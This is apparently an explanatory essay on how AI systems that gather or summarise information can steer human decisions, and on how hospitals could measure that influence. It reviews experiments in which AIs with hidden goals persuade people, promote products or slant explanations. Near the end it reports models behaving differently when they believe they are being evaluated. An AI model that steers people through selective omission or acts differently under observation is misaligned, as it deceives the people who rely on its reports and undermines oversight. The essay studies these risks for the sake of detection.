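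An AI limited to answering questions might still develop goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider this unlikely, though they say the threat needs more research. They reason that the system favours theories with short descriptions, and that a theory with a hidden agenda would need a longer one. Ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the system considers any evidence. However, a real system would only approximate this ideal calculation.

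*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published by Bengio's team in July 2026, presents a formal safety argument for the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. It argues that the Predictor can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. The training data place statements in context, in line with the 2025 proposal to distinguish "someone wrote this" from "this is true". In medicine, a system that treats "heart failure" as something a nurse wrote, and not as a fact about the patient, should be less likely to pass on the label as though someone had confirmed it.

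The 2026 argument covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but it doesn't rule out someone using the Predictor as part of an agent. Bengio now hopes to build such an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could produce one with the same kind of guarantees. The safety case is still mainly theoretical. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, a November 2026 article, describes Scientist AI as still under construction.

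A history-taking AI built on the Predictor would need some way to choose its questions. For scientific research, Bengio and colleagues suggest favouring the experiments expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The same rule could work for interviews. It wouldn't reward the AI for the doctor's decision, so the AI would have no motive to steer the doctor.

The rule could still leave out the question that matters most. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of a clot, and a mild cough that is equally likely to come from an allergy or a cold. Finding out whether there is a clot would remove only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, because the answer is almost certainly "no". Finding the cause of the cough would remove a full bit, so an AI with time for one more topic would ask about the cough.

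Designers could fix this by giving a missed clot much more weight than a misunderstood cough. But Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier has a preference if its designers give one class twice the weight of another. The fix would bring back a little of the preference they want to exclude, unless the weights stayed outside the Predictor. An openly stated preference for finding clots is probably harmless. Still, an AI that is neutral between outcomes won't necessarily ask what the doctor most needs to know.

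### Steering with and without a motive

Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs and Scientist AI's training address cases where an AI has a motive to steer, but the clinical studies mostly found steering that needs no motive. The triage nurses who wrote "CHF" presumably gained nothing from it, and the medical students in Hamburg weren't trying to hide anything when they left questions out. An AI with no goals could have the same effects on a doctor.

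| Proposal | Could the AI gain by steering the doctor? | What could steer the doctor without a motive? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | No, unless its training rewarded it for how users respond | The option it ranks first, or gaps in the data it started with |
| Ordinary oracle | Yes, if it earns rewards for answers that people read | Wording, order and omissions |
| Counterfactual oracle | No, if it cares only about the current reward and other answers don't interfere | A forecast for a world in which nobody sees the forecast |
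| Low-bandwidth oracle | Yes, but only by choosing among the listed answers | A bare label, with no reasons or signs of doubt |
| Scientist AI | No, if the safety argument holds for the real system | A correct answer to too narrow a question, or an explanation it never considered |

The last entry in the table follows from a limitation that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. A system can't examine every possible theory, so its training may miss a good one. In a medical interview, the AI might then never consider a clot and so never ask about bed rest. They would reduce the risk by giving the system all the theories that human scientists have proposed.

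Honesty doesn't solve this problem either. A summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* says that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that this is enough for safety. It may be enough against an AI that deceives people to gain power, but a doctor can find a missing fact harder to notice than a false one.

Tool AI relies most heavily on a person checking its output, so the evidence that doctors accept wrong advice and miss omissions weakens the case for tool AI most. That evidence comes from ordinary mistakes, and the check would probably work even less well if an AI chose its omissions so that a particular doctor wouldn't notice them.

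As AI improves, a system with no motive to steer would probably ask better questions and leave out less, while one with a motive would also get better at finding the facts and wording that sway a particular doctor. Designs that remove the motive therefore matter more as capability grows, even though they would do little about the omissions and misplaced labels that doctors already face.

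## Does the effect hold outside medicine, and for an AI that aims at an outcome?

In most of the clinical evidence, a note or summary influenced trained people by accident. Proposals such as the oracle have to work even if a capable AI is aiming at an outcome, and its answers could go to an investor, an official or an engineer. Researchers have begun to study these conditions, mostly by giving an AI system an outcome to aim for and testing it on ordinary people.

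### Steering people by placing rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to push people towards a choice without saying anything to them. In one experiment, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. Each choice earned either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it couldn't simply put more rewards on its target square. The 157 players still chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

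The researchers first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 earlier players so that it could imitate people. The steering program then practised on this imitation, earning a reward whenever the imitation chose the target. Against real players, the program used the imitation to predict each person's next move. It tended to put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square.

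Players received only true feedback, but they never learned what the other square would have paid. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't order a scan doesn't learn what it would have shown. The comparison has limits, because the program controlled where the money was, while an AI taking a history can't control who has a clot.

In a second experiment, players had to press a key for a common signal and hold back for a rare one. The program controlled only when the rare signals appeared, and it had no information about the individual player. Errors rose from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 signals. In a third experiment, players could send money to the program, which received three times the amount and chose how much to return. When trained to maximise its own earnings, it repaid generously at first and then kept more. The method also worked when the program was trained to equalise earnings instead.

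*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the game with the two squares and launched a competition to find the best way to bias players. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports a hand-designed entry that did about as well as the trained program, with 69.8% of choices going to the target. The entry rewarded choices of the target in an easily followed pattern, which stopped whenever the player chose the other square.

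Accounts of the competition differ on which entry won. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their entry beat all the others, among 3,521 participants. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that mathematical models of choice worked best, and Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) names a schedule based on one such model as the most effective. The organisers may have compared only schedules fixed in advance, which would exclude Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' hand-designed entry because it reacted to each player.

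The players' own experience helped to mislead them. They tried the other side less and less, and because the program hid rewards there when they weren't looking, they found rewards less often when they did try it. Under the hand-designed entry, players who split their choices roughly evenly found 28 rewards on average, and the rest found 24.6.

### Persuading people with facts

AI systems that can talk have more ways to influence people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

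The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told simply to "be as persuasive as you can". Each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change.

More persuasive settings also tended to produce less accurate claims. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that 81% were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive. A ban on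 false statements might therefore leave much of the effect in place.

These results are an imperfect guide to an AI that may only gather information, because the models could argue and answer objections, and participants had nothing at stake in the opinions they gave. A 200-word message from the same model still had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a chat, but that message was an argument, which a medical history isn't supposed to be. On the other hand, people may be less sceptical of a report that looks neutral. In Farina and colleagues' experiment with coloured urns, receivers who knew that the sender wanted to persuade them discounted its evidence, though not enough.

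Akbulut and colleagues compared two kinds of one-sided information in a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read cards that favoured one option, while others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. The AI generally changed more minds than the cards did on public policy and investments. The results were weaker for health, where participants chose between two invented food supplements. In that test, an AI that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

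On public policy, telling the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not clearly change more minds. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar in a trial with 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. An AI with a simple hidden objective could sway them as effectively as one that also used established psychological strategies.

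### An AI with a book to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured choices instead of opinions. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot. The system randomly picked one in five of the displayed books to promote, so people choosing at random would take a promoted book about 20% of the time.

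| How the system promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

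The accuracy figure is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Describing the books unequally seems to have mattered a great deal, while putting a book first made little difference. When the chatbot tried to persuade, it wrote an average of 67 more words about a promoted book than about an alternative. Success was most strongly associated with adding caveats to the alternatives and describing them flatly. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the link may not be causal. But an AI that only gathers information could use both, for instance by writing a paragraph about one diagnosis and a single line about another.

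The stakes were low, and many participants may have been happy with any of several books. Participants the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar instead. A doctor deciding about a clot has more reason to look further than someone choosing a book.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2024 paper, describes another experiment, in which researchers modelled how people combine an AI's prediction with its explanation. They then altered the explanations, but not the predictions, to bias decisions against certain groups. Decisions moved in the intended direction, and people often noticed nothing wrong.

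### Summaries and search answers

Most AI summaries don't promote a product, but they can still change what readers think. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health topics. Summaries stressing benefits made attitudes more favorable and those stressing harms made them less favorable, by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with pages without a summary. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a small effect on attitudes and no detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

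Order mattered more in an experiment on shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four products on a five-point scale. After reading the product's description, participants saw an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after some actual reviews. The researchers had rewritten some summaries to reverse their verdict. A summary moved attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and 0.4 when it came after them. Some of that difference is reasonable, since people have less other information to weigh against what they read early, but the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

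When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants moved further towards the reviews. Between 46% and 60% of ratings didn't change after the summary, depending on the measure and on whether the sources agreed. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

An AI can also present one-sided information without pushing decisions toward that side. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a 2026 experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, tested a chatbot that was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that didn't. The choices of people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together, although such a slant would be expected to drive them further apart. Finding a slant in an AI's reports is therefore not enough to show whether it steers people,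 or in which direction.

Evidence from a working product is rarer. In 2024 the *Washington Post* placed an AI answer above the ordinary results for some readers who searched its site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an analysis of 37,561 readers, concludes that the AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse and increased how much they read in common. The answers influenced what people read next, which may or may not affect what they decide.

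### What could make steering stronger

A more capable AI could know the decider better. In simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues, a program trained on simulated people got them to choose the target 76% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained on a standard learning algorithm. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added less than half a point on average. The two results may be compatible, because watching how someone responds to a hundred choices could be much more useful than knowing their age and party.

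Long contact would give an AI that kind of knowledge, and time to build trust before exploiting it, as the program did in the money game. The effects can also last. A month after people chatted with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the resulting change in their political opinions remained.

Handling many cases would help an AI steer decisions in two ways. If its slant changes one decision in 50, a doctor who sees 100 such patients a year would have only two altered decisions to notice, while a system used for 100,000 patients would alter 2,000. The AI's developers can also train it on the responses it gets, perhaps without intending to teach it persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 conversations to train a program that predicted which of several replies would be most persuasive. Using it to choose replies raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching a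 far larger model. The researchers estimated that ten times more computing power in training would add only 1.6 points.

Trust that the AI has earned is the hardest advantage to remove. Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to check a report thoroughly. If one report in ten contains a serious error, the doctor will find one for every 50 minutes of checking. If only one in 200 does, finding one will take nearly 17 hours, and most doctors would reasonably stop checking. Accidental errors would then do little harm overall, because they are rare. But an AI that aimed at an outcome could report accurately in nearly every case and slant only the few reports that affected that outcome.

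### What could make it weaker

Experts often have their own sources of information. A doctor can examine the patient, just as the shoppers who trusted reviews over a conflicting summary could compare the two. Xu and colleagues found that summaries about benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the topic, but summaries about harms did not. Expertise is only a partial defence, since wrong AI ratings misled even very experienced radiologists who had the mammogram in front of them. This defence would be weaker still if the expert's other sources came from the same AI, or if the AI understood the problem far better than the expert did.

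Feedback from outcomes could also expose a slant, but the players choosing between squares got feedback after every choice and were still misled. To correct a mistaken belief, people need to find out about the options they passed up. Doctors sometimes do, as when they found clots within 30 days in patients they hadn't tested at first. Someone who asks an AI whether a new system is safe to switch on may get no useful feedback until it is too late to change the decision.

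Consulting several advisers helps if they have different goals. Using models from different companies isn't enough by itself. Salvi and colleagues tested five such models and found no clear difference in how well they promoted books when given the same instructions.

### From the clinic to a contained AI

The clinical studies and these experiments both suggest that people act on the information they receive and often don't allow for what is missing. Doctors, shoppers and players of simple games have all done this, whether or not the information was selected with an aim in mind. That is a good reason to expect the same of people who use an oracle or a tool AI.

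The size of the effect is much harder to generalize. The 70% and 61% figures come from one-cent rewards and cheap books, and an expert with a week to investigate might do far better. The effect could also be larger than the clinical figures, because nobody in those studies was choosing facts to defeat a particular doctor's judgement.

A closer test would give a capable AI a hidden target but let it only choose questions and pass on the true answers. The deciders would be experts with real stakes and some ability to investigate for themselves. None of the experiments described here combines these conditions. The chatbots could argue, and the program that placed rewards directly controlled the outcomes. Even that test would show only how far an AI could steer experts when instructed to, not whether it would try without the instruction.

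## How could the influence be measured?

A hospital could start with how often its doctors accept an AI's reports, which its records already show. That figure may include cases where the doctor would have made the same decision without the report.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose two doctors each read 100 reports that propose a decision, and each accepts 93.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
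| Proposals accepted | 93 | 93 |
| Accepted proposals the doctor would have reached alone | 90 | 60 |
| Accepted proposals that changed the decision | 3 | 33 |

The AI changed Doctor B's mind eleven times as often as the other doctor's, yet both doctors have an acceptance rate of 93% and an override rate of 7%. The overseers of g-AMIE also accepted 93% of its messages, but that rate doesn't show whether g-AMIE changed their minds as often as the AI changed Doctor B's or as rarely as it changed the other doctor's.

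A report can also influence a doctor who rejects its conclusion. The doctor may cross out "probably heart failure" and still not ask about bed rest, because the report didn't mention it. An AI that hands over only a transcript has no acceptance rate because it proposes nothing, but its choice of questions can still affect the doctor's decision.

To measure how much an AI's report influenced a doctor, researchers need to know what the doctor would have decided after reading a different report. They can't observe this directly, because a doctor who has already judged a case can't judge it afresh. Instead, they can randomly assign each doctor one of two reports on the same case and compare the two groups' decisions.

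### Three measures

Influence is the change in the probability of a decision when the same case is reported in two ways. For a decision *d*, such as ordering a scan, and two reports *A* and *B*,

influence = P(*d* | report *A*) − P(*d* | report *B*),

where P(*d* | report *A*) is the probability that a doctor who reads report *A* makes decision *d*. Report *B* might come from a nurse, or it might be report *A* with one sentence changed. The answer depends on the comparison. Both groups in the Pakistani trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* had AI advice, so it measured the influence of the planted errors and not of the AI as a whole.

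An average can hide influence. If an AI's reports cause ten patients to get a scan they would not have had, and ten others to miss one they would have had, the number of scans stays the same although 20 decisions changed. Researchers could average the size of the change in each case and ignore its direction, but then chance differences would count as influence. Suppose ten doctors read each version of a case, half of all doctors order the scan, and the report makes no difference. The two groups will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average. Researchers therefore need either many doctors per case or a correction for the gap that chance alone would produce.

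Steering range measures how far a gatherer can move a decision when it tries. For a target outcome *t*,

steering range = P(*t* | gatherer aims at *t*) − P(*t* | gatherer aims away from *t*).

The gatherer must follow the same rules both times, for example to report only true answers and ask at most 20 questions. Suppose 200 doctors each decide whether to admit the same simulated patient. Of the 100 who read reports from an AI told to get the patient admitted, 62 admit. Of the 100 who read reports from an AI told to keep the patient out, 38 do. The range is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. Its standard error is

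√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.38 × 0.62/100) ≈ 0.069,

and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.37. The AI can clearly steer these doctors on this patient, but the trial leaves open whether its power is modest or large. Four times as many doctors would halve the width of the interval.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's admissions example, the gatherer could lead a doctor who reasons perfectly to admit anywhere from none to 60 of every 100 patients, a range of 0.60. A trial may find a smaller range because the AI steered badly or didn't try hard. A more capable system could achieve a wider range under the same rules, so a hospital would have to repeat the test when it changed models.

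Net benefit compares good changes with bad ones:

net benefit = (decisions moved from wrong to right − decisions moved from right to wrong) / all decisions.

If an AI's reports correct 12 decisions in 100 and turn 5 from right to wrong, the net benefit is 0.07. This always equals the rise in accuracy, so researchers can find it by comparing a group with reports (say, 77% right) and a group without (70%). But they can't tell from those two percentages how many decisions the reports changed. The same net benefit could come from correcting 7 decisions in 100 and spoiling none, or from correcting all 30 mistakes and spoiling 23 good decisions.

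Counting every mistake equally can also mislead. Suppose an AI prevents ten needless admissions but causes three missed illnesses. The net result is seven more correct decisions, but a doctor who considers a missed illness four times as bad as a needless admission would say the AI did more harm than good (10 − 3 × 4 = −2).

### Designing the experiment

Simulated patients make all three measures possible. An actor or a program works from a script that fixes the diagnosis and every fact about the patient, so researchers know the answers even to questions that nobody asked. The experiment needs four kinds of gatherer: the two AIs with opposite aims, the AI as a hospital would normally use it, and doctors who take the history themselves. Each patient should be paired with every kind of gatherer, and researchers should randomly assign doctors to these pairings.

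Comparing the last two groups shows whether the ordinary AI steers doctors. Suppose half of the simulated patients need admission, and doctors admit 50% when they take the history themselves but 60% when they read the ordinary AI's reports. The reports are then shifting decisions towards admission, although nobody told the AI to aim for that.

Someone also has to enforce the rules, and an independent reader could do this by comparing each report with the interview and returning any false statement for correction before a doctor sees the report. Discarding reports that break the rules would spoil the comparison, because one AI might break them more often than the other, or on different patients. Researchers should also let some doctors but not others question the patient, to see how much asking questions protects doctors from steering.

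To find out how the AI influences doctors, researchers can vary its choices separately.

| Channel | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Cover bed rest and earlier clots | Leave both out |
| Order | New symptoms first | Old heart failure first |
| Wording | "New breathlessness, cause unclear" | "Worsening breathlessness in known heart failure" |
| Suggested diagnosis | None | "Probably heart failure" |

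Combining the two versions of each of the four channels in every possible way gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 reports. If 320 doctors take part, 20 read each report. To estimate the effect of wording, researchers compare the 160 doctors who read one wording with the 160 who read the other. The comparison is fair because the other three channels are balanced between the two groups. Each of the four comparisons uses all 320 doctors and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Comparing only two of the 16 reports, with 20 readers each, would give a margin of about 31 points.

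Detecting small effects takes large trials. With 100 doctors per group, each making one yes-or-no decision, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 points. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, it needs about 1,600 per group. The Pakistani trial was designed to detect a difference of 8 points with only 25 doctors per group. That number could be enough partly because each doctor worked through six cases and earned partial credit on each, which gives more information than a single yes-or-no decision.

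### Asking for a decision before the report

A cheaper method is to ask each doctor for a decision, show them the report, and ask again. Researchers can then count how many decisions changed in each direction, which they can't do by comparing two separate groups.

But committing to an answer can change how people treat later evidence. A doctor who has just written "send home" may defend that answer against a report that would otherwise have changed it, and the method would then understate the AI's influence. The method can also overstate the influence, because some doctors would change their minds on a second look even without a report, and others may guess that the researchers want to see a change.

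Researchers can check for these problems by adding one group of doctors who read the report without committing first and another who commit and then reconsider without the report. Suppose that none of the doctors would admit the patient at first. After committing, 12% switch to admission when they read the report and 4% switch when they reconsider without it, so the report seems to account for 8 percentage points. If 25% admit when they read the report without having committed, and 4% of similar doctors admit without any report, then the report raises admissions by 21 points, and committing first removed most of that effect.

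The method has a more basic flaw when the AI takes the history. Before the report arrives, the doctor may know only the patient's age and complaint. Almost any report should change a decision based on so little, so a large change would not be a sign of steering. To make a better-informed first decision, the doctor would have to take a history, and would then no longer depend on the AI's questions.

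### Natural experiments

Researchers can sometimes make a random comparison using ordinary hospital work. Some triage nurses write "heart failure" in the reason for the visit more often than others. If patients see whichever nurse is free, breathless patients are assigned by chance to nurses who write it often or less often. Researchers can then compare all the patients of these two groups of nurses, regardless of what the nurse wrote for each patient. This would avoid the main weakness of the veterans study by Ly and colleagues, in which nurses chose whom to label.

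Suppose one group of nurses mentions heart failure for 5% of these patients and another group for 45%. Doctors test 13% of the first group's patients for a clot and 11% of the second's. Mentioning heart failure for an extra 40% of patients goes with a 2-point drop in testing, so each mention lowers the chance of a test by 2/0.40 = 5 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that patients are assigned to nurses at random, which is false if senior nurses take the sickest patients. It also assumes that the nurse influences the doctor's choice of test only through the written entry. A nurse who suspects heart failure might also tell the doctor in person or start a blood test, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the effect of those actions to the entry.

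Detecting the 2-point drop in testing would also take many patients, about 4,100 per group. In the veterans study, only 4.1% of entries mentioned heart failure, so real nurses may differ much less in how often they mention it. If nurses labelled 2% of patients in one group and 12% in the other, the same effect per label would lower testing by half a point, and researchers would need about 70,000 patients per group to detect it.

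If every patient gets the same AI, there is no such lottery. A hospital could create one by running two versions, one of which always asks about bed rest, and randomly choosing a version for each patient. Both versions would have to provide acceptable care. No hospital could let an AI try to keep real patients out of a bed they might need, so researchers have to measure the steering range in simulations.

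### Facts or presentation?

An AI can influence a doctor through the facts it reports and how it presents them. Statisticians call these separate contributions path-specific effects. To estimate them, researchers need combinations that no single AI would produce, such as one AI's facts in another AI's style. The following results, for a breathless patient who has been in bed, are invented.

| Doctors who order a scan | Neutral presentation | Heart failure first and in bold |
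|---|---|---|
| Report includes bed rest | 60% | 48% |
| Report leaves it out | 40% | 35% |

Changing both the facts and the presentation lowers scans by 25 points, from 60% to 35%. Leaving out bed rest lowers scans by 20 points under a neutral presentation but by 13 under the slanted one. The slanted presentation lowers them by 12 points when the report includes bed rest and by 5 when it doesn't. So each change's share of the drop depends on which change comes first. Averaging the two orders gives 16.5 points for the facts and 8.5 for the presentation, which add up to 25.

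Whether an AI influences a doctor through facts or through presentation doesn't determine whether the influence is fair persuasion or manipulation. An AI that hides the patient's bed rest to prevent a scan manipulates the doctor through the facts, while one that prints an urgent warning in red helps through presentation. A suggested diagnosis is hard to classify as either fact or presentation, because an accurate AI's opinion is itself evidence. A hospital can use path-specific effects to find where to intervene, but it can't identify manipulation from them without some evidence about what the AI is aiming at.

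Carroll and colleagues describe a way to look for incentives, using a causal influence diagram. The diagram shows the AI's choices, the things those choices affect, and the reward. The AI has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its choices through that thing to its reward. For a history-taking AI that earns a reward when doctors accept its report unedited, the path is

report → doctor's belief → acceptance → reward.

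The path to the AI's reward runs through the doctor's belief, so the AI has an incentive to shape that belief. If a separate checker rewarded the AI for matching the transcript, the path would bypass the doctor. The AI could still be manipulative, because an AI can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human writing. Carroll and colleagues add that analysts may disagree about what belongs in the diagram, for instance about where a person's beliefs end and their preferences begin.

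Intent is harder to establish. One definition, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the AI had alternatives and none was better given its own goals and beliefs about the world. Researchers usually can't read those goals or beliefs from a language model. Another idea, from Kenton and colleagues, is to check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects.

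Researchers can test whether an AI leaves out information in order to steer a decision. In some trials, they tell the AI that its reader orders a scan whenever a report mentions bed rest. In others, they tell it that its reader ignores bed rest. If the AI leaves out bed rest only for the first reader, the omission depends on its effect on the decision, which is good evidence of that aim. If it leaves out bed rest equally often for both, the omission is more likely a habit.

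Asking doctors whether they felt manipulated is a poor way to measure the influence. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that the question itself may prompt them to say yes. People can also be manipulated while seeing exactly what is happening, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives guilt trips as an example.

### Predicting influence without testing every report

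No trial can cover every report an AI might write. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a shortcut for yes-or-no questions, which is to measure *V*(*x*), the probability that a person answers correctly after an AI puts the chance of "yes" at *x*. This function is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything a designer needs to know about how people respond.

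In one experiment, 1,501 people in the US each judged 30 statements true or false. They could search the web and saw the probability that GPT-4o gave each statement of being true, adjusted to match how often such statements were true. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time by following the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have got by following it. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI because they gave its probability too little weight.

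From this curve, the researchers predicted how accurate people would be under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% |
| People decide and see one of three rough probabilities | 73.2% |
| People decide and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without help | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

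They then tested all five on new participants, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The predicted net benefit of showing people the AI's exact probability was about 6 points.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the method also works for outcomes other than accuracy, such as whether people follow the AI. A hospital could estimate a curve showing how often doctors admit a patient at each stated probability of illness, and use it to calculate a steering range. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients are ill, and doctors admit 5% of patients when the stated probability is 0, 20% when it is 0.3, 60% when it is 0.5 and 95% when it is 1.

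- A gatherer that reveals nothing leaves every patient at 0.3, and doctors admit 20%.
- One that reveals exactly who is ill gets 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 95% = 32% admitted.
- One that uses the crude test from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example leaves 40 patients at 0 and 60 at 0.5. It gets 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 60% = 38% admitted.

If honest reports are limited to these four probabilities, the lowest possible share is 20% and the highest is 38%. The steering range is therefore 0.18, which can be calculated without telling an AI to steer.

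The shortcut depends on the strong assumption that people respond only to the probability. Neither the wording nor the uncertainty behind the number can matter, so "70%" must have the same effect as "either 50% or 90%, equally likely". Agarwal and colleagues presented everything as a number partly to exclude the effect of wording, so the method can't measure the effect of presentation directly. It could still provide a baseline. If doctors who read a written summary admit many more patients than the curve predicts for the same evidence, the gap is an estimate of the presentation's effect.

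The assumption is also less likely to hold when the person and the AI share information. In the experiment, people's unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20). A doctor who reads a patient history taken by an AI gets much of the evidence from the AI, so a hospital would have to repeat the second stage and check the predictions with its own doctors.

The experiment also found another kind of influence, which a count of decisions would not measure. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. They gave the AI too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. This is compatible with the trials in which doctors followed wrong advice, because a person can give an AI too little weight overall and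 still give it too much when it is wrong.

### Where the measurements can go wrong

Measuring net benefit requires knowing the right answer, while measuring influence and steering range only requires comparing decisions. In real clinics, the diagnosis in the patient's record may reflect the AI's report, as it could have in the Boston study of AMIE. Simulated patients have a known diagnosis, but experts may still disagree about whether such a patient should have a scan.

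Even simple facts can be hard to verify. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 of their statements, they disagreed with the answer key on three and couldn't settle another three. If 6% of the key's answers in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, a true net benefit of 7 points will appear as about 6. Errors that aren't random are worse, because if the key tends to contain the same mistakes the AI makes, the AI will look better than it is.

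Doctors who know that researchers are watching may check reports more carefully than they would on a busy night, which would make the measured influence too low. But a simulation can also make them careless, since no patient will suffer. Comparing how long doctors spend on reports in the trial and in ordinary work would give some indication of which problem is greater.

The AI may also behave differently in a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then took a shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34% without the line. For Fable 5.1, the same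 line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single setting, and peralice chose a line that seemed likely to have an effect.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a false description of the purpose moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. A model's beliefs about a test's purpose may therefore affect its behaviour more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

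Knowing how often a model suspects a test is therefore not enough. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's reporting on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, but gave little indication of the effect's size or direction.

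An AI's suspicion that it is being tested matters more when researchers want to know whether it steers without instructions, because it could be even-handed only while it thinks someone is checking. An AI told to aim for an outcome has no reason to hide that it is steering, though it might still hold back. More realistic tests should help, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool that makes tests more realistic by simulating real working conditions. Hospitals could also compare the AI's test interviews with those in its daily logs. If it asks 95% of breathless patients about bed rest in the trial but only 65% in the clinic, the trial result doesn't apply to the clinic.

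### Where the law needs a measure

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone whom a lender had turned down after a poor score asked SCHUFA for details, and SCHUFA argued that its clients made the decisions. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

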